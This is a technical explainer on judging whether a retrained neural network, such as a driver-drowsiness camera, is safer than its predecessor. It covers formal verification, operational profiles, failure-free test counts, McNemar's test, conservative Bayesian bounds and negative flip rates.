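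Plain random testing would have done better. Running one of these networks on 100,000 random inputs would take seconds and estimate a 3% violation rate to within about 0.14 percentage points, with 99% confidence. A verifier is most useful for showing that a region has no violations, which random testing can't do.

A regulator should also ask what the rule covers. Under the ACAS Xu rule, when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score of the network's five options. The system follows the option with the lowest score, so a violation means that the network rates carrying on as the worst choice when there is little danger. That would cause needless turns, not collisions, so a manufacturer could cut the violation rate to zero without preventing any accident. The rate also gives every input equal weight, so it measures the volume of inputs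 that break the rule, not how often pilots meet them.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifiers have improved since 2023. Most leading ones work through the network layer by layer, calculating limits on each neuron's value over a whole range of inputs. If the limits on the network's output guarantee the right answer, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter limits for each.

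Developers of neural network verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The networks in the 2026 problems range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and ACAS Xu has about 13,000. The largest, VGG-16, takes 150,528 inputs. Others, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, classify German traffic signs. The VGG-16 problems date from 2022, however, and some researchers who proposed problems deliberately included ones that a leading tool had failed to solve in time.

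For a camera, the main limitation is which properties can be written down and proved. Nobody can write "closed eyes behind sunglasses" as a range for each pixel. Proofs usually show instead that the network's answer for one photograph stays correct if every pixel changes by up to a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of the scale from black to white. Turning a head changes many pixels by far more than that. One set of problems uses real camera movement, but allows rotations of only about 0.00025 degrees. Covering a 60-degree turn in steps of that size would take more than 100,000 proofs for one object under one lighting condition.

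Even the best tools sometimes fail to verify these small properties. Researchers trained six image classifiers to be easier to verify, then gave the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%. Two of the networks, a standard one and a wider one, sort small photographs into ten classes.

| Network | Correct on the original photographs | Proved correct under small changes | Undecided |
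|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network looks more robust, but if every undecided case turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Undecided cases could also reverse the ranking of an old and a retrained version whenever their share is larger than the improvement.

Verifiers also have bugs. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems in the competition's main track and had one answer marked incorrect, while fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that others can check. Until then, a regulator could reasonably ask for the same result from two independent verifiers.

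The most promising change for retraining is a new format for writing properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, which lets one property refer to several networks. A team could use it to search a region for any input where the old version satisfies a rule and the new one violates it. Proving that no such input exists would rule out regressions and so establish containment, but only for that rule in that region. None of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe compares a network with its retrained successor, so it isn't clear how large a network this would work for.

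### Error rates within ranges of head angle and light

For a camera, describing a region by the scene is more natural than describing it by the pixels. The team chooses parameters such as head angle and light angle, divides their ranges into regions, and measures the error rate in each. It then estimates the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by averaging these rates, weighted by each region's share of real use.

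Suppose the team behind the imaginary drowsiness camera tests both versions on 500 pictures from each of four regions. The figures are again invented.

| Head turn | Light angle | Share of use | Old errors in 500 | New errors in 500 | Old contribution to pfd | New contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60° | Under 45° | 90% | 2 (0.4%) | 3 (0.6%) | 0.36% | 0.54% |
| Under 60° | Over 45° | 6% | 15 (3%) | 15 (3%) | 0.18% | 0.18% |
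| Over 60° | Under 45° | 3% | 100 (20%) | 40 (8%) | 0.60% | 0.24% |
| Over 60° | Over 45° | 1% | 300 (60%) | 75 (15%) | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| All views | | 100% | | | 1.74% | 1.11% |

The estimated pfd falls by 36%. Weighting the regions by their size in degrees instead, with both angles running from 0 to 90, would have cut the error rate from 14.5% to 5.0%, a 65% drop. Both calculations use the same test results, so a manufacturer should have to state which weights it used.

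The result is less certain than it looks in the table. Three errors in 500 ordinary views are compatible with a true error rate of 1.5%, and any rate above 1.3% would cancel the gain. Three-quarters of the team's pictures come from regions that make up a tenth of use. With 20,000 ordinary views and the same observed error rate of 0.6%, the team could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.7%.

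The shares of use are uncertain too. If drivers turn their heads past 60 degrees less than about a quarter as often as the team thinks, the new version is worse overall, because it does slightly worse on ordinary views. If the error rate had fallen in all four regions, no change in the shares could have made the new version worse overall. A manufacturer that doesn't know its operational profile well therefore has a good reason to aim for an improvement in every region, even if the average gain is smaller.

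### Does the simulator match the road?

Few teams can photograph 500 drivers in each region, so most of the pictures will come from a simulator, as they did when Fahmy and colleagues checked SEDE's rules. In their results, a network's accuracy on simulated images can differ widely from its accuracy on real ones. The head-position network trained with the simpler simulator got 87.1% of simulated test images right but only 51.7% of real photographs. With the more realistic simulator, the figures were 85.2% and 51.0%. The network that locates points on a face was more accurate on real images (80.1%) than on simulated ones (43.2%).

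SEDE generates its retraining images with the simulator. If the team then measures the improvement with that simulator, some of the gain may come from the network getting used to artificial skin and shadows. A manufacturer could fairly argue that the simulator's errors affect both versions in the same way, and so don't matter when measuring the change, only if the simulator had played no part in the retraining. The team should use real photographs for at least some pictures in each region, or a second simulator that nobody used for training.

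The result also depends on how the team picks pictures within a region. Fahmy and colleagues chose each setting at random from the range in the rule, so a head turned 85 degrees was as likely as one turned 62. Real drivers probably turn their heads just past 60 degrees far more often than to 85. SEDE's rules also come from separate clusters of failures, so their regions may overlap and don't cover all of the input space. Before adding up contributions to the pfd, a team would have to remove the overlaps and test everything outside the rules as a separate region.

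Verification and scene parameters can be combined. In one set of competition problems, one network judges the distance to a vehicle ahead, and a second generates pictures of the vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for other variation in the scene. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so a proof covers every picture the generator can produce within a range of distances. It doesn't cover pictures that the generator can't produce.

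### Adding up small cells

A team that doesn't know which parameters matter could divide the whole input space into cells. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed this in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), and Dong and colleagues, including Zhao, extended it to larger images and robots. The model estimates the chance that the network misclassifies the next input:

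chance of error = Σ (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (error rate in the cell), summed over every cell

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method first finds how close two points of different classes can be, then makes the cells smaller than that, so each cell should have only one correct answer. This gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

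The method then estimates the operational profile by placing a smooth bump over each recorded point and adding up the bumps, so the total is high where recorded points are crowded. It finds the error rate in each cell by running the network on random points in that cell. The weighted sum of these error rates came to 0.49%.

The network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, more than three times the cell estimate. On another set of artificial points, the test error was 8.0% and the cell estimate was 0.83%. If the test data follow the operational profile, as assumed in the model, both figures estimate the same quantity, so gaps this large need explaining.

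The treatment of empty cells is probably part of the explanation. When a cell contains no labelled point, the correct answer there is unknown, so the method treats the network's most common answer as correct. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. Retraining is supposed to repair those regions, so the method could miss both the original danger and the improvement.

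### Cells and profiles for images

Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild a similar image from them. They used 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs, and estimated the operational profile from those numbers. Each rebuilt image became the centre of a cell containing all images that differ from it by no more than a set amount in any pixel. They tested a random sample of cells and averaged the error rates, weighted by the profile. Testing each cell took 0.43 seconds for the digits and 6.74 seconds for the photographs, so 1,000 cells of photographs would take just under two hours.

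The method can detect a change for better or worse. Dong and colleagues compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training lowered the estimated chance of error for digits, photographs and a simulated underwater robot. For a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, it lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81. They found that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

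The profile is the weakest part of this calculation. Developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of image, and Dong and colleagues suggest correcting for this with expert knowledge or data from similar products. But the confidence limits for images account only for the uncertainty from testing some cells and not others. They leave out any error in the profile and in the cells' error rates, so they will be too narrow.

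The weighting also seems to count frequency twice if the collected images already follow real use. Common kinds of image are then common among the selected cells, and the profile gives those cells more weight as well. Turned heads and other rare conditions would have too little influence. All the cells also surround images already collected, so the method tests only small changes to known scenes. A regulator should ask for the calculation under several plausible profiles, with the same cells for both versions.

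### Where a measured reduction is credible

Measurement is most feasible for a small network with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Engineers can write meaningful rules for it, estimate violation rates by random testing, and try to prove that some regions have no violations. They could use flight records to weight inputs by how often they occur. Even then, any measured reduction in violations applies only to the rules they wrote.

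For image classifiers with up to a few million parameters and small pictures, a verifier can show that the new version is provably stable around more test photographs than the old one. This is good evidence that small disturbances, such as slight sensor noise, will cause fewer errors, but it doesn't show whether the new version handles sunglasses or turned heads any better.

For a full-size driver camera, the most credible measurement is an error rate for each named range of conditions, taken from real photographs of people who were not in the training data. The team can combine these rates into a probability of failure on demand (pfd) if it gives a range for how often each condition occurs. Nobody can yet measure the whole unsafe input space of such a camera. A manufacturer that reports one percentage for it is relying on a simulator, an operational profile or a set of rules, and the regulator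 needs to see whichever was used.

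## How much testing shows that the new version is safer?

The drowsiness camera made three errors in 500 ordinary views, which left its true error rate uncertain by a factor of two or more. Systems that fail much less often need far more tests. The number of tests also depends on whether the team tests the new version alone, compares it with the old one, or counts the old version's record as evidence for the new one.

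### Testing one version alone

The simplest case is a version that passes every test. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below p. If the true pfd were exactly p, the system would pass one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The team chooses n so that this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

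A system must pass 29,956 tests without a failure to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For any claimed pfd p, the number of tests at 95% confidence is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up, or roughly 3 ÷ p. At 99% confidence, the claim of a pfd below 0.0001 needs 46,050 tests.

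A system that meets the claim can easily fail this test. One with a pfd of 0.00005, half the claimed figure, would have only a 22% chance of passing all 29,956 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a pfd of about 0.0000017, nearly 60 times lower than the claim. The team can plan to allow one failure, but it would then need about 47,400 tests.

The amount of testing needed becomes impractical for fatal car accidents. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car kills no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation also assumes a constant rate of accidents. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020),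 this assumption may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but most developers would change the network during 12.5 years of testing.

### Independent and representative tests

The formula is valid only if the tests are representative (they follow the operational profile) and independent (one result doesn't affect the chance of the next). A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 29,956 pictures in under 17 minutes. If they all showed one alert driver looking straight ahead, they would meet neither condition, but the formula would still give 95% confidence.

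Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor isn't sure that tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first. A system with a pfd just above 0.0001 would then pass any number of tests with probability about 0.9999, so a million passes would be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

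In one example, a hypothetical assessor has a 5% suspicion that test results tend to repeat. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 0.0001 rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures might mean that the system is excellent, that the tests are all easy, or that whoever judges the answers is missing failures. If the assessor can't rule out the last two explanations, a longer run eventually favours them.

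*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a few failures could help build confidence, because they show that the tests can expose a failure and that results can differ from one test to the next. Confidence could then approach certainty, though only after many more successes. Confidence also held up when the assessor thought the system might contain no faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but hardly for a neural network. For a system that could not be fault-free, 100,000 passes supported an upper bound of 0.000047 on the probability of failure on demand, at 99% confidence, if the tests were independent. With doubts about independence, the bound could be as high as 0.1.

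The remedy is mostly to collect data carefully. A team testing a driver camera should use many drivers and journeys and take few images from each. It should also slip in some images the old version is known to get wrong, to check that the people or software judging the answers catch the errors.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

The drowsiness camera fails on more than 1% of views, so it has almost no chance of a long failure-free run. But a manufacturer claiming an improvement can compare the old and new versions on the same images. Suppose it tests both on 10,000 new images and gets these results.

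| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,660 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 240 |

The old version made 300 errors and the new one 280. The difference in error rate is

(60 + 240) ÷ 10,000 − (40 + 240) ÷ 10,000 = (60 − 40) ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 percentage points

The 240 shared errors cancel out, and only the 100 images on which the versions disagree help to show which version is better. The 9,900 images on which they agree help to show how good both versions are.

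McNemar's test, which the American psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses this fact. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The question is then how often 100 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The usual approximation is

(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.00

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the new version passes, with a p-value of 0.046. (The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the versions are equally good.) But many textbooks recommend a correction because errors come in whole numbers, which gives (20 − 1)² ÷ 100 = 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly also gives 0.057, so the new version fails by either method. If the team tests only whether the new version is better, and not whether it is worse, the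 exact p-value halves to 0.028 and the new version passes.

A team that chose the method after seeing the results could therefore report whichever verdict it preferred, so the acceptance criterion should specify the method as well as the pass mark. The evidence is also fragile, because a repaired error could become a new one if the reviewers changed their minds about one half-closed eye. The split would then be 59 to 41, and even the most lenient two-sided version of the test would give a p-value of 0.07.

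A confidence interval is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.004 to 0.396 percentage points, so retraining may have achieved almost nothing or about twice the measured improvement. A regulator who mainly wants to know that the new version is not much worse can be fairly satisfied, because even a 99.9% interval rules out an increase in the error rate of more than about 0.13 percentage points.

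Testing both versions on the same images greatly reduces the number of images needed. If the team had tested each version on its own set of 10,000 images and got the same 300 and 280 errors, the p-value would have been about 0.4. The team would have needed about 56,000 images per version to measure the difference as precisely as it did with shared images. Even with shared images, 10,000 is rather few. If retraining truly fixes errors on 0.6% of images and introduces errors on 0.4%, a test of this size has only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, the team needs about 19,400 images.

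Real comparisons can have far fewer disagreements. The two versions of the lung-scan reader Fibresolve disagreed about ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time.

McNemar's test also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If 50 of the 60 repaired images show one man in one pair of sunglasses, the team has repaired something closer to 11 errors than 60. The team can count drivers instead of images, or use a method that treats each driver's images as a group. It still has to weight the images by how often each kind occurs in real use.

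### Does the old version's record count?

A comparison like this is feasible when errors are common. If both versions fail once in a million demands, almost any practical test will produce no failures and no disagreements. But the manufacturer may have years of safe operation with the old version and will want to use that record.

Engineers call this sort of evidence "proven in use". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts it only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, the old version's record doesn't count towards a retrained network. They think one could reasonably call the rule "too Draconian", because small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. The old record is still relevant, if a little less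 so, but it is difficult to work out how much less.

A natural way to do this is Bayesian inference, which starts with an assessor's beliefs, written as probabilities (the prior), and updates them as results arrive. A full prior gives a probability to every possible range of the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

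Suppose, as in one of Salako and colleagues' examples, that an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car causes at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. The company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, at most one in 100 million, which is about the human rate. The assessor hasn't said where the remaining 10% of belief lies. CBI puts it just above one in 100 million, because a much worse car would soon reveal itself, while one that only just misses the target could go a long way without an accident. The odds that the car meets the target start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1:

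9 × e^(0.0000000099 × miles) = 19, so miles ≈ 75.5 million

Without the initial belief, the failure-free formula would require about 300 million miles of driving. The belief therefore replaces three-quarters of that driving, so a regulator should want to see what supports it.

### The worst case for a replacement

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this method to a new version that people believe to be no worse than the old one. In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old pfd is p and has confidence c that the new pfd is no higher. The expected pfd is the average over everything the assessor thinks possible. With probability c the new pfd is at most p, and with probability 1 − c it could be anything up to 1, so

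worst-case expected pfd = c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.0001 and c = 0.99, the worst-case pfd for the new version is 0.010099. That is about a hundred times the old pfd, even though the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as good as the old.

Nearly all of the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) comes from the assessor's 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor hasn't said how much worse it might be, so the calculation assumes that, if it is worse, it fails every time. This adds 0.01 to the expected pfd, while the other 99% of belief adds only 0.000099. To bring the total down to 0.0002, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the new version is no worse.

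No real team would release a camera that fails on every image, and a few tests would expose the fault. After n tests without a failure, the worst-case prior therefore shifts the probability that the new version isn't safer to a lower probability of failure on demand (pfd), one that would give the version some chance of passing all n tests. The table applies Littlewood and colleagues' method to an old version with a pfd of 0.0001.

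| Failure-free tests of the new version | Worst-case expected pfd, 99% sure it is no worse | 90% sure | 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.1001 | 0.5001 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0038 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.00049 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 | 0.00014 | 0.00038 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001004 | 0.000104 | 0.00013 |

Ten tests remove most of the penalty in the first column, and a thousand remove nearly all of it. But a thousand passes are weak evidence by themselves, since a system with a pfd of 0.0005 would pass all thousand tests 61% of the time. The low figure depends mostly on the team's initial 99% confidence.

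The new version's calculated pfd never falls below 0.0001, however many tests it passes, because "no worse" includes "exactly as good" and CBI always uses the least favourable case. To get a lower figure, the assessor must be able to say that the old version's pfd may have been much lower than 0.0001. Littlewood and colleagues show that some confidence that the old system had no faults removes this limit, but again, it is hard to believe that a neural network has no faults. A detailed prior for the old pfd also helps.

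Littlewood and colleagues warn against applying beliefs about the old version unchanged to the new one and then updating them with the new tests. This method is optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, because it allows test results to make the new version look better than the old one ever was, which the assessor never claimed. In one of their examples, the expected pfd starts at about 0.001. After 100,000 failure-free tests, this method gives about 0.000009, while the conservative calculation gives 0.000026, nearly three times as much.

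### Where the confidence comes from

The answer therefore depends on c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it. For bug fixes, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers who try to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse.

Salako and colleagues give six situations in which someone might claim an improvement. The driver-camera examples here are imaginary.

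| Ground for the claim | Example | Why some doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods produced the new system | A new supplier trains a replacement network with stricter checks | A good process sometimes gives a bad result |
| Engineers removed known defects | The team repairs errors with sunglasses | Fixes can introduce new faults |
| Engineers added independent protection | A steering sensor can also trigger the drowsiness alarm | The addition may have a design fault |
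| Earlier tests had more of the conditions that strain the hardware | Tests had more darkness than real use does | The team may have misjudged which conditions are hard |
| Earlier tests had more of the conditions where software usually has faults | Tests had more unusual poses | The pattern holds on average and may not hold for this system |
| The same product moves to easier conditions | A camera proven in lorries goes into cars | It may still do badly there, even seriously so |

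Retraining on observed errors belongs in the second row. Salako and colleagues would base the confidence on how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable. For neural networks, that record isn't reassuring. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained three networks in three ways each to test SEDE, four of the nine retrained networks were less accurate than the originals. A manufacturer could use its own retraining history, provided it counted the attempts it abandoned.

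A comparison on shared images is probably a better source. If the assessor initially thought every possible split between repaired and new errors was equally likely, then finding 60 repaired and 40 new errors makes it about 98% probable that the new version has the lower error rate on that kind of image. The team can't count those images again as tests in the later calculation, and 98% is still far from the near-certainty that a pfd of 0.0001 requires.

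Adding an independent safeguard supports a much stronger claim than retraining does. If the safeguard can only add alarms, the combined system misses a sleeping driver only when both parts do, so it catches every sleeping driver the original system would have caught. However, false alarms may increase.

The claim becomes weaker if the team also retrains the network that the safeguard backs up. Suppose the old network missed 100 sleeping drivers and the safeguard caught 90 of them, leaving 10. The retrained network misses only 50, but the safeguard catches just 30 of them because they are a different kind of miss, leaving 20. The car has become more dangerous even though the network has improved, so the team has to test the network and the safeguard together.

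### When old miles help

Salako and colleagues calculated how much the old version's driving record reduces the driving needed to test the new one. If we are 90% confident that each version of the car in the earlier example meets the goal of one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, one of their formulas gives the following requirements for claiming the human rate with 95% confidence.

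| Miles by the old version without a fatal accident | Miles the new version must drive |
|---|---|
| None counted | 75.5 million |
| 1,000 | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A long record with the old version can reduce the new driving needed by more than three-quarters. In the other two rows, strangely, a little evidence from the old version makes the task slightly harder, and an enormous amount makes it even harder.

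After 10 billion safe miles, the old version was very likely superb. The assessor has left a 5% chance that the new version is worse, and hasn't ruled out that this happens exactly when the old version is superb. So under the worst-case prior, if the old version is extremely good, the new one just misses the target. A similar problem arises with 1,000 safe miles. Under the worst-case prior, some of the probability that the new version is good is tied to the old one being very unsafe, and even a short safe record makes that combination less likely.

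Nobody holds either of these beliefs. Salako and colleagues treat such results as a reason to look for something the assessor knows but hasn't stated. They also warn against trying several sets of beliefs and keeping the one with the most favourable answer. The claim of improvement must be strong to be useful. In their example, the assessor was 90% confident that each version met its goal but only 80% confident that the new version was no worse, and the claim did not change the amount of driving required.

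In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and now faces an easier summer with the same software. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and set a target pfd below 0.001 per driving scenario. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds very little. They leave software changes to future work. But needing about eight winter scenarios to replace one summer scenario, when only the season has changed, suggests that a manufacturer shouldn't expect old miles to count for much after retraining.

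For retrained networks, the strict rule in IEC 61508 is therefore more defensible than it first appears. It wastes evidence, but it is simple, and no one can loosen it by choosing a convenient value of c. Misplaced confidence in an old record has also led to serious loss. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's navigation platform in Ariane 5 because they believed the new rocket would make no harder demands on it. Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in 1996.

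### Failures during the test

Sometimes the new version fails partway through a planned failure-free run, and the team retrains it on the failure and wants to restart the count from zero. Restarting is less strict than it looks, because it discards the failure along with all the earlier successes.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter 1997 rule by Bev Littlewood and David Wright. The assessor counts both the failure and the successes, and assumes that the fix changed nothing. In their example, the system must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every probability of failure on demand as equally likely, the system needs 4,602 tests without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. A team that restarts its count after a failure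 on test 1,000 would finish after 5,602 tests. Even if the failure came on test 4,602, the total would be 9,204, so restarting always takes fewer tests than the 1997 rule.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires even more tests. When the assessor specifies only a few beliefs, consistent with the same starting point, one set of calculations requires 46,861 tests if there are no failures and 52,320 if there is one. If the assessor's initial beliefs are too vague, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

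The records have to be detailed as well. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that even conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can be dangerously optimistic with such logs, because it gives the worst case only for the evidence it is given. They also limit their results to the period between significant updates, and give further training of the classifier as an example.

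### Are these bounds too harsh to use?

There is a good case that these bounds are too conservative. An assessor who is 99% sure of an improvement gets a figure for the new version's probability of failure on demand that is a hundred times worse than the old version's. Ten billion safe miles driven by one version count against the next. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their estimates may be too conservative to go directly into a safety case, and that an assessor may need more optimistic models. Harsh bounds could also do harm, because drivers would keep the worse version while the manufacturer ran tens of thousands of extra tests to release a real improvement.

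Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper calls the complaint "misguided". CBI's answer can be only as pessimistic as the stated beliefs and test results allow, so an absurd answer means the evidence hasn't ruled out an absurd possibility. The assessor can then look for evidence that does. In the replacement example, ten tests were enough to rule out the camera that always fails.

The bounds are most useful for checking other people's claims. If a manufacturer's own model gives a pfd of 0.0001 for the retrained network, a regulator can calculate how large c would have to be for the conservative method to give the same result. A value of 60% is reassuring, but 99.99% means that the claim depends on trusting the retraining. Where errors are as common as they are for a driver camera, the manufacturer can avoid most of this argument by comparing the old and new versions on 20,000 new images.

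For very rare failures there may be no practical test, and the manufacturer can only limit how widely the new version is used at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, while its fleet may eventually make a hundred million or more. The test flights can't support a prediction for the type's whole lifetime, but they only have to support one for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose managing the roll-out of self-driving cars in this way. A carmaker could likewise send a retrained network to a thousand cars before sending it to a million, though the people in those thousand cars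 would bear the risk while the evidence is gathered.

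## How can retraining look like an improvement when it is not?

A team can calculate the sample sizes and confidence limits described so far correctly and still release a worse model, because these calculations assume that each test score is a fair measure of the model. The retrained model may score higher overall but make errors the old one did not, or it may have scored best of many attempts by luck. Small declines may also have added up over several retrainings, or the test may no longer resemble real use.

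### New errors behind a better average

Training adjusts each weight to reduce the errors on the current batch of images, and images outside the batch don't affect the adjustment. If engineers retrain the drowsiness camera only on turned heads, a weight that used to help with forward-facing eyes can change in ways that make the camera worse at reading them. Researchers call this loss of ability catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the old images back in, as IEE's engineers usually do, limits it.

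A retrained network can make new errors even when it trains on all the old data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but their answers differed on 10.4% of the test set. If each network was right on half of those photographs, replacing one network with the other would fix errors on 5.2% of the test set and create errors on another 5.2%, leaving accuracy unchanged.

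Yan and colleagues call each regression a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that flip this way. They measured it for several kinds of update, using a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | New errors (negative flips) | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
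| Same design and data, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Larger network of a different design | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
| Twice as many training images, trained from scratch | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Twice as many training images, starting from the old weights | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% | 6.94% |

The bottom row most closely matches what a manufacturer does when it retrains on new examples. The error rate fell by 3.66 percentage points, which any team would report as a success, but the new version made nearly one new error for every two it repaired. It would still easily pass McNemar's test, which only checks whether repairs outnumber new errors. A regulator therefore needs the list of flipped images as well as the totals, so that someone can check whether the new errors are more dangerous than the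 old ones.

The regulator should also ask how the manufacturer calculated the rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studies flips in language models, divides by the number of cases the old version got right instead of by all cases. Calculated that way, the 3.28% in the table becomes 4.6%.

Yan and colleagues found that the networks tended to be unsure about images that flipped, but they were also unsure about many that didn't, so testers can't use uncertainty alone to predict which images will flip and test only those. The title of the 2026 paper indicates that no single warning sign works everywhere for language models. Rerunning a stored set of test images can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new version still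 gets right but can now get wrong after a tiny alteration that the old version withstood.

### Training for fewer new errors

Yan and colleagues' main remedy is focal distillation, which penalises the new network for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. For each training image,

penalty = ordinary training error + w × (distance between the old and new networks' outputs)

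where w is 1 if the old network got the image wrong and 6 if it got it right. The small weight on the old network's mistakes may look odd, since nobody wants the new network to copy them. But when the researchers set it to zero, the method barely worked, apparently because the new network has to see all of the old one's behaviour to imitate the good part of it.

Focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% when the same design was trained again, and raised the error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. It cut the negative flip rate from 3.28% to 2.39%, without reducing accuracy, when training continued from the old weights on twice as many images.

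Reducing flips can substantially raise the overall error rate. In one experiment, the new version had both a larger network and more training data. One form of focal distillation reduced flips from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error rate from 23.81% to 28.56%. Per 10,000 photographs, that meant about 120 fewer new errors but about 475 more errors in total, presumably because the method trained the stronger network to match the weaker one's answers. A manufacturer that advertised the lower flip rate would have made the less accurate of two available models look like the better one.

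Averaging the answers of several networks works better. With 16 networks in both the old and the new version, flips fell to 1.70%, and the error rate also fell, to about 26%. However, the system then has 187 million parameters instead of 12 million and has to run 16 networks on every image, which is a heavy computing load for a chip in a car. Yan and colleagues consider this approach impractical for large systems.

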